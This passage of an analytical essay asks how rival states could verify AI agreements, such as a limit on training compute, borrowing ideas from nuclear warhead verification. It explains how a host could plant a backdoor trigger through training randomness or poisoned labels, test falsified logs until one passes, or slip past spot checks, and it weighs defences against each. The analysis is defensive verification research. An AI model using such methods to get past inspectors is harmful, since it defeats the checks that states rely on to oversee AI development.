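His method works because the violation he considers needs thousands of chips. Rigging a learned inspector might need only one computer, so the odds of catching it would be the same as for a single rigged warhead instrument. An AI chip also has far too many transistors for current methods to examine completely. Baker and colleagues list comparing a scanned chip with its declared design among the unsolved problems.

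### If the inspector supplies the weights

An inspector that cannot examine the host's model could train its own. It would then have no reason to fear a trigger planted by the host, and limiting the model's output would reduce how much sensitive information the host could lose. This resembles the proposal by Brotz and colleagues for warhead instruments, in which the host supplies the hardware and the inspector supplies the program.

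The host will still want to know what it is letting into its building, but once it has a copy of the model, it can privately test falsified logs until one passes. A state that knows how a radiation detector works must still find the material to fool it, whereas editing a log takes almost no effort. Baker and colleagues describe the same trade-off for tests on AI models, because a host that sees the tests in advance can cheat on them more easily.

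The proposed solution is *Confidential Computing*, a security feature in some processors. The inspector encrypts its model, the host encrypts its logs, and only an approved program on a particular machine can decrypt both. Each side reads the program's code beforehand. The processor then runs the program without revealing either side's data to the other, and signs the result to show which program produced it. Chip designers including Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has used the technology in a pilot project with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

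Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break current versions. Both sides would also be relying on the company that designed the chip and the factory that made it, and the factory will be under some government's jurisdiction. It is hard to think of a supplier of advanced AI chips that both the United States and China would trust in a dispute with each other.

### Training the same model twice

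If neither side will accept the other's model, they can train one together. Joint training could help the inspector more than jointly designing a detector would, because each side can repeat the whole training process separately and they can compare the results exactly.

1. The two sides agree on the training examples, the program and its settings.
2. They generate the random numbers that training needs, which set the starting weights and the order of the examples. Each side contributes a secret number before seeing the other's, as in a fair draw among instruments.
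3. Each side trains the model at home, on its own computers.
4. They compare hashes. If these match, both have the same model, and neither has altered the weights on the way.

Goldwasser and colleagues found that control over the random numbers used in training can be enough to plant a backdoor, even if the trainer uses the agreed data and program. They therefore want either the checker to supply the numbers, the trainer to prove that it drew them fairly, or several independent parties to generate them together.

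The main advantage is that neither side has to trust the other's hardware during training. To produce the same wrong weights on both sides, a cheat would have to tamper with computers in two rival states in exactly the same way.

The usual obstacle is *numerical non-determinism*, where the same program can give slightly different results each time it runs. Computers round their calculations, so the order of the steps matters. Suppose a machine keeps only three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.8 and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. If it starts with 100, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 after each addition and ends with 100. AI chips divide long sums among many processing units and may combine the parts in a different order each time. Each training step builds on the one before, so tiny differences can grow, and even one changed digit gives a completely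 different hash.

The two sides could accept weights that nearly match, but they would have to agree on a tolerance, and a cheat could hide a small change within it. Detector drift gave the host the same opportunity. It would be safer to remove the variation by fixing the order of every sum, or by using whole numbers that need no rounding. Both approaches may slow training, but that hardly matters for a small model, which each side could train on ordinary processors with identical software.

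For a large language model, repeating the training is barely practical. Large-scale training, as Baker and colleagues define it, takes thousands of advanced chips running for several months, and each side would need that much equipment. The two sides could start from an existing model and jointly train only the final stage, but they would inherit any backdoor its maker had put in.

### Poisoned examples

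Matching hashes do not show that the training data were sound. If the host slipped in examples that teach the model to ignore a certain phrase, both sides would train the same trigger into the same weights. The logs carry this risk because only laboratories know what real logs look like, and they would probably have to supply many of the examples.

Kaneko's preprint of October 2026 offers some reassurance about backdoors that enter a model only through the labels on its training examples, such as a log marked "limit kept" that shows the limit being broken. Kaneko argues that a defender with full access to the model and as many labelled examples of the trigger as the attacker used can run the same training process and recover the rule that triggers the backdoor. If a trigger is too complicated for anyone to learn from examples, the model cannot learn it either.

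The experiments on four language models were consistent with this. Both the attack and the reconstruction succeeded when the secret behind a trigger was simple, but did no better than chance when it was cryptographically hard.

Joint training complements this proof. The proof does not cover triggers that someone plants through the random numbers or by editing the weights, but agreed random numbers and repeated training should block both routes. The proof also does not cover examples that an attacker has constructed around a secret key, and joint training does not protect against them.

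Finding the trigger at all is the harder problem. The defender in the proof already knows which examples contain the trigger, whereas an inspector with a million logs, a few hundred of them poisoned, does not know which ones are poisoned. Kaneko acknowledges that access to the model does not by itself provide such examples, and that reconstructing a trigger is a different task from detecting that one exists. The result would help an inspector who had already caught the host once and wanted to know the full extent of the trigger.

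Readable data are still easier to check than weights. The inspector can look for logs whose labels contradict their contents, write some of the examples itself, and insist on a plain rule for labelling. If the limit is a number of operations, a short program can check every label, so the parties may not need a learned model.

### Spot checks on training

When repeating the whole training run would take too much computation, the inspector can repeat part of it. The trainer saves the model's weights at regular intervals. The inspector picks a saved version, runs the next stretch of training from it, and checks whether the result agrees with the next saved version. Researchers call this approach *proof-of-learning*.

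Baker and colleagues include it in a scheme for monitoring whole data centres. A small group of computers that both sides have physically secured would rerun parts of the declared work. Power meters and other sensors would estimate the data centre's total computing, so that undeclared work would show up as a discrepancy. They list two unsolved problems: recognising code and data designed to deceive the spot checks, and estimating how much power a given job should use.

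Spot checks are good at detecting widespread falsification. Suppose the trainer has saved 1,000 stretches of training and the inspector reruns 50 at random. If the trainer falsified 100 of them, the inspector has about a 0.5 percent chance of missing them all. But planting a trigger might require interfering in only one stretch, which the inspector would miss 95 percent of the time. Spot checks are therefore better suited to verifying an agreement about how much computing a laboratory does than to authenticating a trained model that acts as an inspector.

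### Proving what a committed model computed

A *zero-knowledge proof of inference* lets a checker confirm that a particular model gave a particular answer without revealing the model or the data. *Inference* is the use of a model after training.

In the case of the logs, both sides would first agree on a model and record its hash. The laboratory would also publish a hash of its logs, which would reveal nothing useful about the logs but would prevent the laboratory from changing them later. It would then run the model on its own computer and send the foreign government the verdict, with a mathematical proof that the model with the first hash produces this verdict when given the logs with the second hash. The foreign government could check the proof on its own computer.

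The laboratory's computer would no longer have to be trustworthy, because a rigged chip that altered the verdict could not produce a valid proof. This would remove the problem that has troubled warhead inspectors most, which is that they cannot examine a machine after it has handled secrets. The logs would never leave the laboratory, and nobody would need to select instruments at random or seal them.

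Producing a proof takes extra computing. Goldwasser and colleagues noted in 2022 that similar proofs for training would require the trainer to do considerably more work than honest training alone. A model with 8 billion weights does about 16 billion operations for every word or part of a word it reads, so a proof for a log of 100,000 words would have to cover at least 1.6 × 10¹⁵ operations. If proving took 10,000 times as long as running the model, a verdict that took a minute to reach would take about a week to prove, a delay that a laboratory might accept once a year but not every day.

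The proof shows only that the agreed model produced the answer. If the model contains a trigger and the logs contain the phrase that activates it, the laboratory can give a valid proof of a false verdict. If someone falsified the logs before publishing their hash, the proof applies to the falsified logs. Such proofs could replace the trusted computer when a trained model acts as inspector, but the parties would still have to authenticate the weights and confirm that the logs are accurate.

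### What AI verification studies take from arms control

Baker reviewed the record of nuclear verification to see whether states could verify agreements on AI, and he expresses "qualified optimism". In each of three categories of agreement (non-proliferation, limits on US and Russian arms, and test bans), the strongest verification system in wide use has had no known major failure. Weaker early versions did fail, most seriously when Iraq came close to building a bomb undetected despite IAEA inspections. He concludes that AI agreements would mostly face problems that states have managed before. But states would first have to develop affordable and private ways to check chips, and set up a limited inspection system that they could expand later.

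His evidence is strongest on access and secrecy. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. New START inspectors counted the warheads on a missile while a soft cover hid their shape. Inspectors protected their own equipment with seals and cameras, authenticated its data, and tested the equipment with known materials.

However, this record comes almost entirely from counting missiles, measuring non-secret nuclear material, and detecting explosions, not from information barriers. A trained model acting as inspector is more like an information barrier than a soft cover, because the inspecting side sees a verdict instead of the item itself. The successes Baker describes are therefore good evidence that rivals will accept inspectors near their secrets, but weak evidence that they can authenticate a machine that judges secrets for them.

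*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* argues that nuclear checks rest on physical measurements that trained experts can validate against objective standards, and that AI has no equivalent method for detecting harmful outcomes in advance. The claim about nuclear checks is fair for tape measures and neutron counters, but less so for measurements behind an information barrier, which the inspector's experts cannot validate either.

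The disagreement is partly about what inspectors would check. Baker wants them to track specialised chips, which are physical objects with serial numbers. Inspectors can work out from the chips how much computing a state could do. It is much harder to establish what the state did with them, and someone might want a trained model as inspector for that task.

The studies also differ on how far an open design can create trust. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a mechanism to AI chips that would act as a trusted third party. Its design would be fully open source so that every state could audit it. As with warhead instruments, publishing a design does not show that a particular chip follows it. Baker and colleagues give this difficulty more weight, describing untrusted suppliers as a severe problem for security features built into chips. They expect that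 states could get around most of the technical methods until research has made substantial progress.

Which safeguards work also depends on the assumed opponent. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers states that might spend billions of dollars to defeat verification. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes an agreement in which the chips would only verify compliance, and states would deter cheating by threatening to stop complying themselves. That threat works only if the verification can withstand a state that spends billions to defeat it.

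Baker and colleagues combine six layers of verification. Three are technical, and the others are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. If each layer missed a violation 30 percent of the time, and the layers were completely independent, all six would miss it less than once in a thousand times. In practice, the true figure would be higher, because the same government could pressure the staff, control the buildings and tamper with the chips. Even so, a trained model is much less dangerous as one source of evidence among several than as the only inspector, since an engineer could report a secret training run without knowing about the trigger that hid it from the model.

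### Rules short enough to read

Replacing the learned model with a short program that both sides can read would be the equivalent of using a simpler warhead instrument. Baker and colleagues suggest that a sealed computer could run hard-coded compliance tests, or perhaps let human testers or AI agents examine the data step by step.

For the limit on training, the program could be very short:

1. For each run, multiply the number of chips by the running time and by an agreed speed for that type of chip.
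2. If the run started from saved weights, use their hash to find the run that produced them, and add that run's total.
3. If any total exceeds 10²⁶, or a starting hash matches no declared run, show "limit broken". Otherwise show "limit kept".

This catches the laboratory that split its training in two, because the second run's total includes the first. The program doesn't need to interpret the engineers' notes. Experts on both sides could read every line of it in an afternoon, and any hidden trigger would have to appear in those lines. The program needs perhaps 50,000 operations for 10,000 runs, about 30 billion times fewer than the language model in the earlier estimate, so a zero-knowledge proof would take far less computation.

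The parties still need to authenticate the computer that runs the program, although a simple one would do. They could use an old processor like the 6502, or rely on the proof and let the laboratory use any computer it likes.

A laboratory could enter a false hash or leave out a run, and the short program would not detect it. A language model might detect a contradiction in the notes, which is the best argument for using one. But a laboratory willing to falsify the figures would presumably rewrite the notes too, and with a copy of the model it could keep revising them until they passed.

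The same approach might work for the Chinese warhead protocol. Lyu and colleagues report that fakes with less uranium-235 produced markedly fewer neutrons, whatever the pattern of rods. Adding up the counts from all the detectors and comparing the total with a threshold might therefore catch many of the fakes that the network detects. The paper does not compare the network with such a rule, so it gives the parties no reason to accept the added difficulty of authenticating a network.

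Some rules are hard to express as arithmetic. An agreement might forbid training on data that would help someone build a biological weapon, but no short program can reliably recognise all such data. Baker and colleagues warn more generally that a technical limit, such as a number of operations, may not capture what governments want to prevent. If the parties insist on readable rules, they could end up with an agreement that is easy to verify but doesn't address the danger.

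In such cases the parties could use a learned model only to flag documents for closer inspection, under procedures that protected the host. The short program would give the verdict on everything it could measure. A hidden trigger could still prevent the model from flagging a document, but the inspector would be no worse off than without the model, as long as the inspector did not treat the absence of a flag as evidence of compliance. The host would need a limit on the number of flags, because each one reveals something about its files.
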